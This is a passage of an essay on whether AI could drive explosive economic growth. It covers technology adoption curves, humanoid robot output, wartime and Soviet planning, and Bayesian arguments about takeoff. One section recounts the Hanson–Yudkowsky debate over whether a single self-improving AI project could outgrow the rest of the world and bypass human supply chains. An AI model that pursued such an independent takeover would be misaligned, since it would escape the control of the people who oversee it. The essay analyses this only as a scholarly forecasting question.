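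Revenue would become stronger evidence as it approached those levels. A few useful products, such as programming assistants, could account for $81 billion, but they would be unlikely to account for $2.6 trillion, which is about 5% of the $50 trillion that Potlogea and Ho estimate people earn for work AI could eventually do. If AI companies earned that much while still growing quickly, AI would probably be doing a substantial share of the world's paid work.

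### How technologies spread and become cheaper

A new technology can grow quickly at first because hardly anyone has it. As more people adopt it, fewer potential customers remain. The simplest model of this is the logistic curve, in which

growth rate = r × (1 − share of the market already reached)

If r is 50% a year, the technology grows at a rate of 49.5% a year when it has reached 1% of its market, 25% when it has reached half and 5% when it has reached 90%. It takes almost five years to go from 1% to 10%, and a little under nine more to reach 90%. Because the early part of the curve is nearly exponential, data from that stage are of little use for predicting where growth will stop.

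The approximate doubling times in the table come from the International Telecommunication Union for phones, the International Renewable Energy Agency for solar power, the International Energy Agency for batteries, the International Federation of Robotics for factory robots and Epoch AI for computing.

| Technology | Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | Subscriptions | 1990–2000 | 1.6 years |
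| Mobile phones | Subscriptions | 2010–2023 | 17 years |
| Solar panels | Installed capacity | 2000–2010 | 2 years |
| Solar panels | Installed capacity | 2010–2024 | 2.5 years |
| Electric-vehicle batteries | Yearly demand | 2021–2023 | 1.7 years |
| Electric-vehicle batteries | Yearly demand | 2023–2024 | 3 years |
| Industrial robots | Number in use | 2014–2024 | 6 years |
| Nvidia AI chips | Total computing power | 2019–2024 | 10 months |

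Growth in phone subscriptions slowed because almost everyone who wanted a phone had one. By 2023 there were about 8.9 billion subscriptions, more than one for every person on Earth. Growth in industrial robot installations slowed much earlier. Factories have installed between 500,000 and 560,000 robots a year since 2021, and most of them still repeat a narrow range of movements in car and electronics plants.

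Solar power has kept growing quickly for much longer, helped by falling prices. In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of making an aeroplane falls by a steady percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. For solar panels and lithium-ion battery cells, the price falls by roughly 20% per doubling, so ten doublings cut it by about 89%. Lower prices bring in new customers, so the market can take longer to fill.

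Prices fall with each doubling of cumulative output, so each further fall takes longer as an industry matures. A manufacturer that has made 1,000 units doubles its total by making another 1,000, but one that has made a billion must make another billion. If yearly output stops growing, each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before, and prices level off even though the learning curve still holds.

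AI computing has grown faster than the other technologies in the table, but much of that growth comes from higher spending. If total computing power doubles every ten months while the price of a calculation halves every 30 months, as Erdil and Besiroglu found for chips, spending has to double about every 15 months, and cheaper chips account for only a third of the growth. Companies can keep increasing spending this fast for a while using profits and investors' money, but not for decades in an economy that grows by 3% a year.

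Fast growth in one technology can also have little effect on the whole economy. Solar capacity grew more than a thousandfold between 2000 and 2024, but solar panels supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and world economic growth didn't speed up.

### Humanoid robots

The forecasts of an industrial explosion depend on robots that can do most physical work. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had doubled every six months since 2022. Total robot output, including drones and wheeled machines, doubled about every three years. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated robot industry could in theory double about every year.

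Epoch AI examined whether parts shortages would limit robot production and found that manufacturers could get enough of most parts. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a compact gearbox that turns a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Present supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, or about 750,000 four-legged robots. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach that limit in mid-2028. Epoch AI expects suppliers to make more reducers as demand grows.

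The same trend would take output to about 16 million humanoids in 2030, but the growth of earlier products gives little reason to expect this. Tesla delivered about 22,000 cars in 2013, only slightly more than the number of humanoids made in 2025. Its deliveries doubled about every 1.6 years until they reached 1.8 million in 2023, and then stopped growing. Yearly iPhone sales grew faster, doubling about every 14 months from 12 million in 2008 to 125 million in 2012. The iPhone was a small product that factories could assemble largely from parts the electronics industry already made, and people knew what to use it for.

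Humanoid robots have yet to prove useful, so factories could make half a million a year without adding much to the world's supply of labour. Epoch AI reports that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, and that developers rarely demonstrate a robot handling new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. At those speeds, a robot that can do a job and works 20 hours a day does two to seven hours of human work. In the central case, by contrast, Binder assumes that one robot replaces about four people.

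Prices might fall quickly if demand appears. If humanoid robots followed the same learning curve as solar panels, the price of a $100,000 robot would fall to about $11,000 as cumulative output grew from 20,000 to 20 million. But nobody has made enough humanoids to measure their learning curve. Six-month doublings from a very small base are better evidence of investors' interest than of how fast a mature robot industry could grow.

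### Whether one project could outgrow the world

The companies in the records above took customers from others, but none came close to outgrowing everyone else combined. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether AI could make this possible. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve itself so fast that it became more powerful than the rest of the world put together. Hanson expected growth to speed up across the whole economy, with many competing projects buying from and learning from one another.

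Hanson's first reason is that economic growth is the sum of many small advances. In a later essay quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he writes that growth has been steady because "innovations are typically tiny compared to the world economy". To overtake everyone, a project would need one extremely powerful innovation or a long series of innovations that nobody else could match.

His second reason is that companies depend on other people's progress. In the 2008 debate, he imagined a firm called UberTool that makes tools for its own use, including tools for making better tools. Real toolmakers' growth is limited because they buy most of what they need, and their own tools improve only a small part of their work. To outgrow the world, an AI project would also have to stop rivals from using its discoveries and solve the coordination problems that every large organisation has.

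Yudkowsky replied that the UberTool example leaves out recursive self-improvement, because UberTool's tools don't make its engineers any cleverer. He compared recursive self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, where the chain reaction died away until each fission caused, on average, slightly more than one further fission. The reaction then grew by itself, although little else about the pile of uranium had changed. He also doubted that projects could easily trade advances, because one AI's knowledge might not fit another's design.

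*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* sides with Yudkowsky and argues that a superintelligent system could build its own economy from scratch, whatever the human economy looked like. A commenter objects that this assumes the conclusion, because a project gets such a system only after pulling ahead of everyone else, so the system's abilities can't explain how the project pulled ahead unnoticed. The post also questions whether Hanson has any rule for deciding which historical trends apply to AI. Another reply is that the post offers no alternative way of estimating how fast AI will grow.

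The speed of improvement matters a lot here. Suppose rivals reach each level of capability exactly six months after the leader.

| Leader's doubling time | Leader's advantage over rivals |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

A six-month lead matters little when technology improves at its ordinary speed, but it would be overwhelming if AI capability doubled every week. Hanson's view therefore holds only if improvement stays slower than this, or if ideas spread faster as improvement speeds up.

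So far, ideas have spread easily between AI companies. Anthropic passed OpenAI on some measures in 2026, and then OpenAI regained ground with new models and lower prices. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers. This spread of ideas fits Hanson's expectation and counts against Yudkowsky's doubt that AI projects could share what they learn.

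AI companies also depend heavily on outside suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing, through contracts with companies including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. It attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Its revenue, at a run rate of $81 billion, equals about 0.07% of world GDP. That revenue would have to double about every five weeks to match the world's current output within a year.

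Yudkowsky has been closer to right than Hanson about how AI works. Hanson expected AI systems to need many specialised parts, much as an economy needs many firms. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to beat every earlier Go program by playing against itself, without studying human games, and Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his view. Language models have since learned law, programming and translation through one broad training method. AI also does a growing share of AI research, and Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026.

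None of this directly tests Yudkowsky's threshold, because he expects the decisive change only when AI can keep improving itself without people. He expects a superintelligent AI to bypass ordinary supply chains by inventing nanotechnology, but no AI project has yet shown that it can do without its suppliers. About half of the spending in Anthropic's contracts is due after 2030.

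## Whether a deliberate planner could exceed past growth

Companies pursue their own profits and most governments want people to be comfortable, so hardly anyone has tried to make a whole economy grow as fast as possible. If that is why growth was slow, past rates are a poor guide to what a determined planner could do. But a planner would still face any limits set by materials, construction times and the difficulty of inventing things.

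### Evolution and design

The main argument that growth could exceed past rates comes from biology. Yudkowsky points out in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Natural selection works on variants that arise by chance, and a variant dies out unless it helps its carriers within a generation or two. A change that would speed up all later evolution therefore won't spread if it is a disadvantage now, whereas a person can foresee the benefit and accept the disadvantage.

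In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky imagines two observers arguing about brains before human civilisation. The sceptic says that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing anything complex, so nobody should expect them to design whole machines within centuries. Yudkowsky wanted to show how absurd human intelligence would have seemed in advance, and he accepts that the story proves nothing about AI.

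In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 summary, Hanson argues that people overtook chimpanzees because their culture let them share and build up useful knowledge, and that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements by a wide range of users and builders. *A History Of Foom* applies this to later jumps in growth. Long trade routes spread domesticated seeds and animals between farmers. Early in the Industrial Revolution, farmers ran small trials on their own land and reported the results through societies and journals. On this view, markets and culture already do much of what a planner would do, and a planner who replaced them would also have to replace millions of experiments.

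Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's argument against history. If changes to whatever does the designing matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did. Hanson finds the three jumps similar in size. Yudkowsky replied that growth is a bad measure of how fast designs improve. If wolves become better hunters but each needs more food, for example, the same land may support fewer of them. His reply is fair, but it also means we can't use his comparison to predict how fast output will grow.

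Neither of them thinks past growth was close to a fundamental limit. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson is "quite confident" that innovations could spread much faster than they do. Their dispute is mainly about invention, but even without new inventions, a planner might speed up growth by investing in the right industries.

### A planner starting from today's economy

The growth rates Binder calculated apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The second part of his series estimates how long the present American economy would take to reach that mix. He divides the economy into 71 industries and imagines a planner who decides, at every moment, how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. He assumes that robots and AI can do all the work from the first day, using today's production methods.

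The planner can't make any industry produce more than its equipment allows. The output of each product has to cover what other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out equipment, household consumption and new investment. Consumption can't fall below its present level, and foreign trade stays as it is.

The planner also needs a goal, such as producing the most electricity or the most shoes after a certain number of years. If the period is long enough, this choice hardly affects the early investments. This follows from the turnpike theorem, which Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow set out in 1958. The best plan moves quickly to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stays close to it for most of the period, and turns to the final goal only near the end. The theorem gets its name because this mix is like a turnpike, or motorway, which is worth a detour on a long journey.

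For example, the earlier economy that makes only steel and machines grows fastest when steelmaking and machine building have equal amounts of machinery. Suppose it starts with $150 billion of machinery in steelmaking and $50 billion in machine building. The planner stops investing in steelmaking and uses every new machine to make more machines. Machine building then grows at a rate of 0.9 a year while steelmaking shrinks at 0.1. After 1.1 years each has about $134 billion, and the whole economy can grow at its maximum rate of 0.4. Even a planner who wanted only steel would begin this way if the deadline were far enough off.

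In Binder's model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States now makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy takes the longest to grow of the important industries, because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of equipment. Binder treats the output of utilities, mainly electricity and gas, as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years utility output takes to grow, assuming no construction delays.

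| Scenario | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants used as at present | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Central robot and computing costs, plants used as at present | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Central costs, plants running around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Construction delays and consumption slow the planner down. The next table shows how many years the first doubling of energy output takes with plants running around the clock.

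| Largest share of output invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

With half of output invested and a half-year delay, the second doubling takes only another 2.3 years. Energy output grows about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the industries that make equipment can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for parts saves a few months at most, since people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

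The first doubling isn't much faster than past growth. By China's official statistics, its electricity output nearly doubled in the five years from 2002 to 2007, with people doing the work. But China was catching up and could buy foreign equipment, while Binder's planner is limited to today's level of trade. The larger difference is that the planner's economy then speeds up, whereas China's electricity growth later slowed.

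Binder assumes that the planner knows exactly what every industry needs, foresees the whole path, controls all investment and never waits for a permit. He doesn't model a market economy with the same robots, so his results don't measure how much planning adds. The shortest time in the first table, 2.4 years, comes mainly from running plants around the clock, which a private owner with cheap robots would also have good reason to do.

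### The American war economy

The Second World War is the best example of a rich country redirecting its economy towards one goal. The table uses figures from the US Army Air Forces, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Census Bureau's historical statistics.

| Measure | 1940 | 1944 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft made | 6,000 | 96,000 | 16-fold |
| Real GDP (1940 = 100) | 100 | 177 | 1.8-fold |
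| Electricity (billion kilowatt-hours) | 180 | 280 | 1.6-fold |
| Steel (million short tons) | 67 | 90 | 1.3-fold |

Aircraft production more than tripled in 1941 but rose by only about 12% in 1944. Over the four years, it still grew far faster than the industries that supplied energy and materials. Binder's model has the same pattern, with machinery expanding much faster than energy. A planner can multiply one small industry quickly by giving it workers, factories and metal from elsewhere, but the whole economy can't take them from elsewhere. American carmakers, for instance, stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and turned their plants over to military work.

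US GDP grew by about 15% a year during the wartime mobilization, which is very fast for the world's most advanced economy. Much of this growth came from people who hadn't been working, and an economy can bring in its unemployed only once. Unemployment was 14.6% in 1940 by the official measure and 1.2% in 1944. The number of people at work, including the armed forces, rose by about 36%, and the average week in manufacturing went from 38 hours to 45. Output fell by almost 12% in 1946, as the government stopped buying weapons and people left the forces.

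Even the 15% figure is uncertain, because the government was the only buyer of bombers and tanks, so their prices are a weak guide to their value. The economic historian Robert Higgs has argued that the official figures greatly exaggerate wartime growth. Urgent planning also didn't make factories more efficient overall. Alexander Field's *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023) attributes much of the decline to the disruption of switching to unfamiliar products and then back again.

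### Forced saving in the Soviet Union and East Asia

Soviet planners tried to raise growth for much longer. From 1928, the government took grain from farmers, held down consumption and put the resources into heavy industry. Investment roughly doubled as a share of output. Official statistics showed national income growing by almost 14% a year from 1928 to 1940, but Western estimates are usually 5 to 6%, and the Soviet economist Grigorii Khanin's estimate was about 3%. Some of this growth was catch-up, as Soviet engineers copied American and German plants and millions of farmers moved to factories. More than five million people died in the famine of 1932–33, which followed the seizure of farms and grain.

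Soviet growth had slowed to about 2% a year by the early 1980s, although investment remained high. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, 1995) attributes the slowdown to a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The planners kept adding machines while the workforce had almost stopped growing, so each new machine raised output by less than the one before.

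Governments in East Asia combined high investment with private companies and exports. Alwyn Young (1995), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, found that Singapore's output grew by 8.7% a year from 1966 to 1990, while its total factor productivity grew by only 0.2% a year. Investment rose from about 10% of output in 1960 to more than 40% in the 1980s, and the share of the population at work rose from 27% to 51%, an increase that could not be repeated. Chang-Tai Hsieh later estimated Singapore's productivity growth from wages and returns on capital and got a figure about two percentage points a year higher, so better production methods may have mattered more than Young thought. Young found productivity growth of around 2% a year in Taiwan and South Korea, which is respectable but far from explosive.

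Forced saving eventually stopped raising growth because capital has diminishing returns. In the first section's production function, permanently doubling the share of output invested eventually raises output by 35%. If that increase takes 20 years, it adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterward.

Full automation would remove this limit. In the earlier example of a fully automated economy, investing 30% of output gave growth of 5% a year. Investing 60% would give 15%, for as long as people accepted the lower consumption. The Soviet slowdown is therefore weak evidence against fast growth under a planner whose robots can build more robots, though it is better evidence about the other problems of planning, such as false reports from factory managers and goods that nobody wanted.

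### Who has the necessary knowledge

Economists argued about such problems long before computers. In 1920, Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist economy couldn't allocate capital sensibly, because without private owners there would be no market prices for machines and factories. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself. Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that the board could never collect the facts it needed. Much useful knowledge is either local and short-lived, such as which lorry has room for another load, or a skill that people can't put into words.

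Binder's planner doesn't face this difficulty because the input-output tables contain all the information it needs. Even so, he used 71 industries because solving the problem for 398 was impractically slow. A faster computer could handle 398, but a real economy has millions of products. The tables also average good factories with bad ones, and they describe past methods, so they would quickly go out of date if the economy doubled every year or two.

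In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect AI to weaken Hayek's argument in two ways, by turning local knowledge into data that a company can move and by making it possible to analyse far more data in one place. A shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now find such patterns in its sales records.

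Their model compares two arrangements for a chain of cafés, in which either the local managers or the headquarters own the shops. A manager who owns her shop keeps something if she falls out with the chain, so she has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If only she can have that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning her ovens, and local ownership is always better. If AI can record the knowledge and pass it on, central ownership is certain to be better when

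λ > 1 + 3α

Here α is the share of the value of the manager's extra effort that she could get by working alone, and λ is how many times as valuable that effort becomes when headquarters directs all the shops together. If she could get 20% alone, central ownership is sure to do better once coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. If she could get half, the threshold is 2.5 times. Central ownership can also do better below these thresholds if the headquarters' own investments matter enough.

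The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence largely consistent with this, but they acknowledge that the existing studies, which mostly concern older information technology, don't yet cover transformative AI. They also discuss conditions that could still favour decentralisation. The model is about who should own a firm's assets, so a larger firm in it still buys from suppliers and competes for customers. Extending its conclusions to one planner for a whole economy would take a much stronger argument.

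Better communication could also make large projects more productive. A speaker in a discussion of the economics of AI published by Epoch AI notes that dividing a project among many people is hard because each knows little about what the others are doing. AI systems that exchanged information faster could ease this problem, which growth models usually leave out. Hanson's doubt about coordination within large organisations applies here too, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies only that a superintelligence would find coordination easy.

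Full automation would weaken part of Hayek's objection. If AI systems ran every factory, much of the skill that workers can't explain would be in software that a planner could copy. But the planner would still have to find out what people want and which untried methods work. Hayek thought competition was valuable partly because it leads people to discover these things, and the many small innovations Hanson describes depend on people being free to try ideas that a planner might reject.

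### What a market would do without a planner

A competitive market would gain much of the planner's advantage. When Binder's planner needs more machinery, a market economy with the same robots would have a shortage of machinery, so the price would rise and companies would profit by making more. Solving the planner's problem mathematically also gives a price for every scarce product, and companies that faced those prices and correctly foresaw how they would change would choose the same investments as the planner. The planner's remaining advantage here is foresight, since real investors often guess wrong, though real planners do too.

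Investors could also start the process without controlling the whole economy. In a simpler calculation, Binder imagines a group that puts a fixed share of GDP each year into a fully automated set of factories, which reinvest everything they make. If f is that share, g the factories' growth rate and k the capital needed per unit of yearly output, the time until the factories produce as much as the whole original economy is

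ln(1 + gk ÷ f) ÷ g

If g is 0.6 and k is 3, investing 13% of GDP a year takes about 4.5 years and investing 0.1% takes about 12.5, close to Binder's figures of five and twelve. In the United States, 0.1% of GDP is roughly $31 billion a year, and Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each invest more than that. A few large companies could therefore start an industrial explosion if the robots were good enough and governments let them build.

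Companies would also change their production methods without a planner's orders. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* predicts that effective interest rates will rise sharply once capital can reproduce quickly, which would give companies reason to switch to the faster-growing methods described earlier. High interest rates would also encourage saving, although people who expected to be much richer soon might prefer to spend more now.

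Markets do worse when the benefits of an investment go to other people. A company that pays for research can't charge everyone who later uses the idea, so it invests less than would be best for the whole economy. Yudkowsky similarly argues that civilisations neglect better ways of doing research because the results are slow, uncertain and available to everyone. A government could pay for such work, approve power lines, or guarantee to buy a transformer factory's output before its customers exist, all without planning the rest of the economy.

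Forced saving is the planner's advantage that a market is least likely to match. In Binder's long-run estimates, consumption cuts the growth rate by almost half. The effect is much smaller during the first doubling. With a half-year delay, raising the share of output invested from 30% to 50% brings that doubling forward from 5.3 years to 4.3.

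## Whether the simplest reading of history counts against a fast takeoff

No economy at the technological frontier has ever grown by 30% a year. Many people conclude that the simplest forecast is that growth will continue as it has, and that predicting a sudden acceleration requires unusually good evidence. Their reasoning resembles Occam's razor, the principle that when two explanations fit the facts equally well, we should prefer the one that assumes less.

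Few writers on takeoff mention Occam's razor by name. Sceptics usually talk about past trends, prior probabilities or the burden of proof. In an online discussion of long-run growth, one supporter of Kremer's population model praised its simplicity, because it fits history with a single curve while Hanson's model needs several. But in Kremer's model growth accelerates for as long as population can rise with output, so an appeal to simplicity doesn't automatically favour slow growth.

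### Why flexible theories need more evidence

Bayesian statistics gives the razor a precise form. Suppose that under one theory, growth over the next decade will average either 2% or 3%, with equal probability. A more flexible theory allows any whole-number percentage from 1% to 20%, all equally likely. If growth turns out to be 3%, that result had a probability of 50% under the first theory and 5% under the flexible one. Someone who found the two equally plausible beforehand should now think the first is ten times as likely as the flexible one. Growth of 12% would instead rule out the first theory but not the flexible one.

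The same reasoning applies to curves. Steady exponential growth needs two numbers from the data, a starting level and a growth rate. Roodman's curve needs a third, B, which sets how strongly growth accelerates. Hanson (2000) either adds together four exponential curves or joins three curves with a separate number for the sharpness of each transition. Both methods need eight numbers.

Under a common approximation called the Bayesian information criterion, each extra number has to make the data more probable by a factor equal to the square root of the number of observations. Hanson had 54 estimates of world output, so his five extra numbers would have to make those estimates about 21,000 times as probable as a curve like Roodman's does. Raising the probability of each estimate by only about 20% would be enough. But the criterion treats the estimates as independent, and many early ones aren't.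 Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* traces all of Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single source.

Steady growth is the simplest of these models, but it doesn't fit the historical record because the growth rate rose so sharply after 1820. Much of the debate concerns whether the growth rate rises exactly in proportion to output, which would mean a B of one. Roodman points out in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that rejecting that value doesn't imply steady growth, because growth accelerates at any B above zero.

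### Whether an acceleration needs special evidence

The simplest argument for doubting a fast takeoff is that growth in the leading economies has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, and a theory that includes a future jump explains those years no better than one that doesn't. The jump is therefore an extra assumption that needs its own evidence.

How much the steady record counts against a theory that predicts a jump in growth depends on when the theory says the jump will happen. Suppose it says the jump will come in one of the twenty decades after 1900, each equally likely. Twelve of those decades have passed without a jump and eight remain, so the record is 40% as probable under this theory as under steady growth. Someone who initially considered the two equally likely should now give the jump theory a probability of 29%.

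Forecasts of explosive growth from AI usually claim instead that growth will jump once machines can do nearly all work. Machines can't do that yet, so these forecasts also predict ordinary growth up to now, and the twelve decades aren't evidence for or against them. Their supporters still have to show that such machines will arrive.

A simple rule can also produce a complicated curve. Suppose a machine that can replace a $50,000-a-year worker costs $1 million a year, and its cost falls by 20% annually. For 13 years companies have no reason to buy the machine, and then they suddenly do. A steadily falling price is enough to explain the change, even though a curve fitted to output would have to include a break and a new growth rate.

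Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. The data fit a doubling every 18 months of calendar time and a doubling every 18 months of researchers' working time equally well. The two would differ only if the researchers were themselves software running on the latest chips. Doublings would then still come every 18 months if the law follows calendar time. If it follows working time, the first would take 18 months, the next nine and the one after that four and a half, so all of them would fit within three years unless some physical limit stopped them.

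Yudkowsky didn't think this example was realistic. To estimate how strong the actual feedback was in 2008, he imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, but no other knowledge from that time. He guessed that a doubling would take them 17 months instead of 18, because computing power wasn't what limited their work.

In the same debate, Hanson compared forecasts of an AI explosion to the business plans of internet start-ups, which often showed sales rising slowly and then shooting up. A founder could find many models of demand in which a million-dollar investment earns billions, but very few such investments do. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google did grow like that. Hanson's point still holds, because when only a few of many attempts succeed, a plausible model of rapid growth is weak evidence by itself.

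Hanson also preferred theories that hundreds of economists had tested over decades. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's model of machine intelligence added new assumptions to standard growth theory but left out minds that think faster than people. A forecast that uses familiar equations can therefore still rest on many assumptions.

A sceptic who extends the trend in GDP and an advocate who extends the trend in AI inputs, such as training compute, can both claim to assume no change in trend, but they reach different forecasts. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an explosion follows if AI inputs keep growing at anything like their current rates. Its author gives a probability of about 60% to growth well above 10% a year, and perhaps above 100%.

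*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives examples of extrapolations that were too high and others that were too low. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams took the growth of coal extraction as a model for all technology and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A century later, the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%. Fisher and Severini say that forecasters who use curves like Modis's assume what the curves are supposed to explain, which is that growth will level off.

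A fast takeoff also doesn't require a break in the trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes speed from suddenness, since growth can become very fast by accelerating smoothly. Guns improved gradually over centuries, even though each component was a distinct invention. Powered flight arrived more suddenly, partly because few people were working on it. So did nuclear weapons, because a chain reaction needs several conditions to be met at once. The post concludes that a sudden jump needs specific reasons, but there is "not a colossal burden of proof" against one.

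### Counting by centuries or by doublings

Past accelerations offer another way to estimate the probability of a new one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for someone who knows only how often an event has happened. If it has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it will happen in the next trial is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. After 10,000 sunrises in a row, the rule gives a 1 in 10,002 chance that the sun won't rise tomorrow.

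Growth has sped up greatly twice, with farming and with industry. Hanson estimates that output doubled 7.6 times during the farming era and 9.2 times in the industrial era up to 2000, for a total of about 17 doublings in roughly 10,000 years. The table applies Laplace's rule to this period and to Hanson's whole record, which also includes 8.9 doublings during the foraging era.

| Record | Unit | Number of units | Chance of an acceleration in the next unit |
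|---|---|---|---|
| Since farming began | Centuries | 100 | 3% |
| Since farming began | Doublings of output | 17 | 16% |
| Last two million years | Centuries | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Last two million years | Doublings of output | 26 | 11% |

At 3% growth, output doubles about every 23 years, or about four times in the next century. If we apply the rule to each doubling in turn, adding each one that passes without an acceleration to the record, the chance of at least one acceleration over those four doublings is 47%. If we instead count by centuries since farming began, the chance is 3% for almost the same period.

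Measuring history in doublings is no simpler than measuring it in centuries, because either choice requires an assumption about what makes growth speed up. Doublings make more sense if accelerations come from accumulated people and ideas, as Kremer thought, because each recent century has contained far more of both than an ancient one. Centuries would make more sense if accelerations came from something that happens at a constant rate, such as rare changes in climate.

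The 47% isn't the probability of a fast takeoff either, because both past accelerations took centuries or longer and neither brought growth near 30% a year. Laplace's rule also treats every unit alike, which would be wrong if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change, as Garfinkel thinks it may have been.

### Whether many things have to go right at once

Another objection is that a fast takeoff depends on too many assumptions. AI would have to do nearly all intellectual work, robots would have to do nearly all physical work, energy and materials would have to be available, governments would have to allow construction, and investors would have to pay for it. If each of the five assumptions has a 60% chance of holding, the chance that all hold is only 8%.

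*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a similar argument about AI that improves itself. One bottleneck is enough to slow the process, he says, so sustained rapid improvement requires overcoming every major one. Better computer hardware, for example, needs new mines, factories and power supplies, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

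Multiplying the five probabilities is correct only if meeting one condition doesn't change the chance of meeting the others. AI that cleared one obstacle would probably help to clear others, as Erdil and Besiroglu argued about their nine objections. If the first condition has a 60% chance of being met, and each later one has an 85% chance once those before it are met, the combined probability is 31%.

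Some routes to fast growth are alternatives, so they don't all have to work. In 2008, Yudkowsky described his own case this way, as several reasons to expect a sudden rise, not all of which had to be true. Suppose there are three routes, each requiring two conditions, and every condition is independent and has a 50% chance of being met. Each route then has a 25% chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 58%. If all three routes share one condition, such as permission to build, that chance falls to 44%. If the shared condition has only a 20% chance, it falls to about 18%. Adding more routes that depend on the same condition therefore can't strengthen the case much.

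Sceptics have an advantage here, because they need only one serious bottleneck. With ten independent candidates, each with a 10% chance of lasting, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. But a lasting bottleneck can still allow a lot of growth. In the earlier weak-links example, people had to keep doing a tenth of the work forever, yet output could rise a hundredfold before that stopped further gains. Someone who expects ordinary growth after machines can do most work is assuming that some obstacle will last and keep growth low throughout. Thorstad's standard of thousandfold improvements overnight is also far more demanding than a doubling of the economy in a year.

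### Thorstad's case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, and he thinks extraordinary claims need correspondingly strong evidence. He applies this standard to the prediction that AI will improve its own intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that showing that such growth is physically possible isn't enough, because many things grow quickly for a while and then slow down.

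He applies this standard to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, each generation of AI could make at least as large an improvement as the one before it. As support, Chalmers suggested that a relatively small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important.

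Thorstad objects that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the same relationship would hold through many generations of machines. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. These are good objections to Chalmers's evidence, but they don't show that his conclusion is false.

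Bostrom models the growth of intelligence as the effort spent on improving it divided by the difficulty of each improvement. He gives several reasons why the difficulty might stay low. For example, engineers who had copied a human brain into software might quickly find ways to simplify it and run it faster, or an AI trained on a small collection of text might improve by reading a huge library. Thorstad accepts that such gains are possible but sees no reason to expect them to be large and lasting enough for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom himself thought improvements to copied brains might soon bring diminishing returns.

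One of Thorstad's other arguments depends on the choice of unit. He cites research in which exponentially more computing produced only steady gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. But Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in chess and Go, are logarithmic. Ignoring draws, a player with a 400-point advantage is ten times as likely to win as to lose. A steady gain of 100 points a year therefore multiplies the odds of beating an opponent whose rating stays the same by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth.

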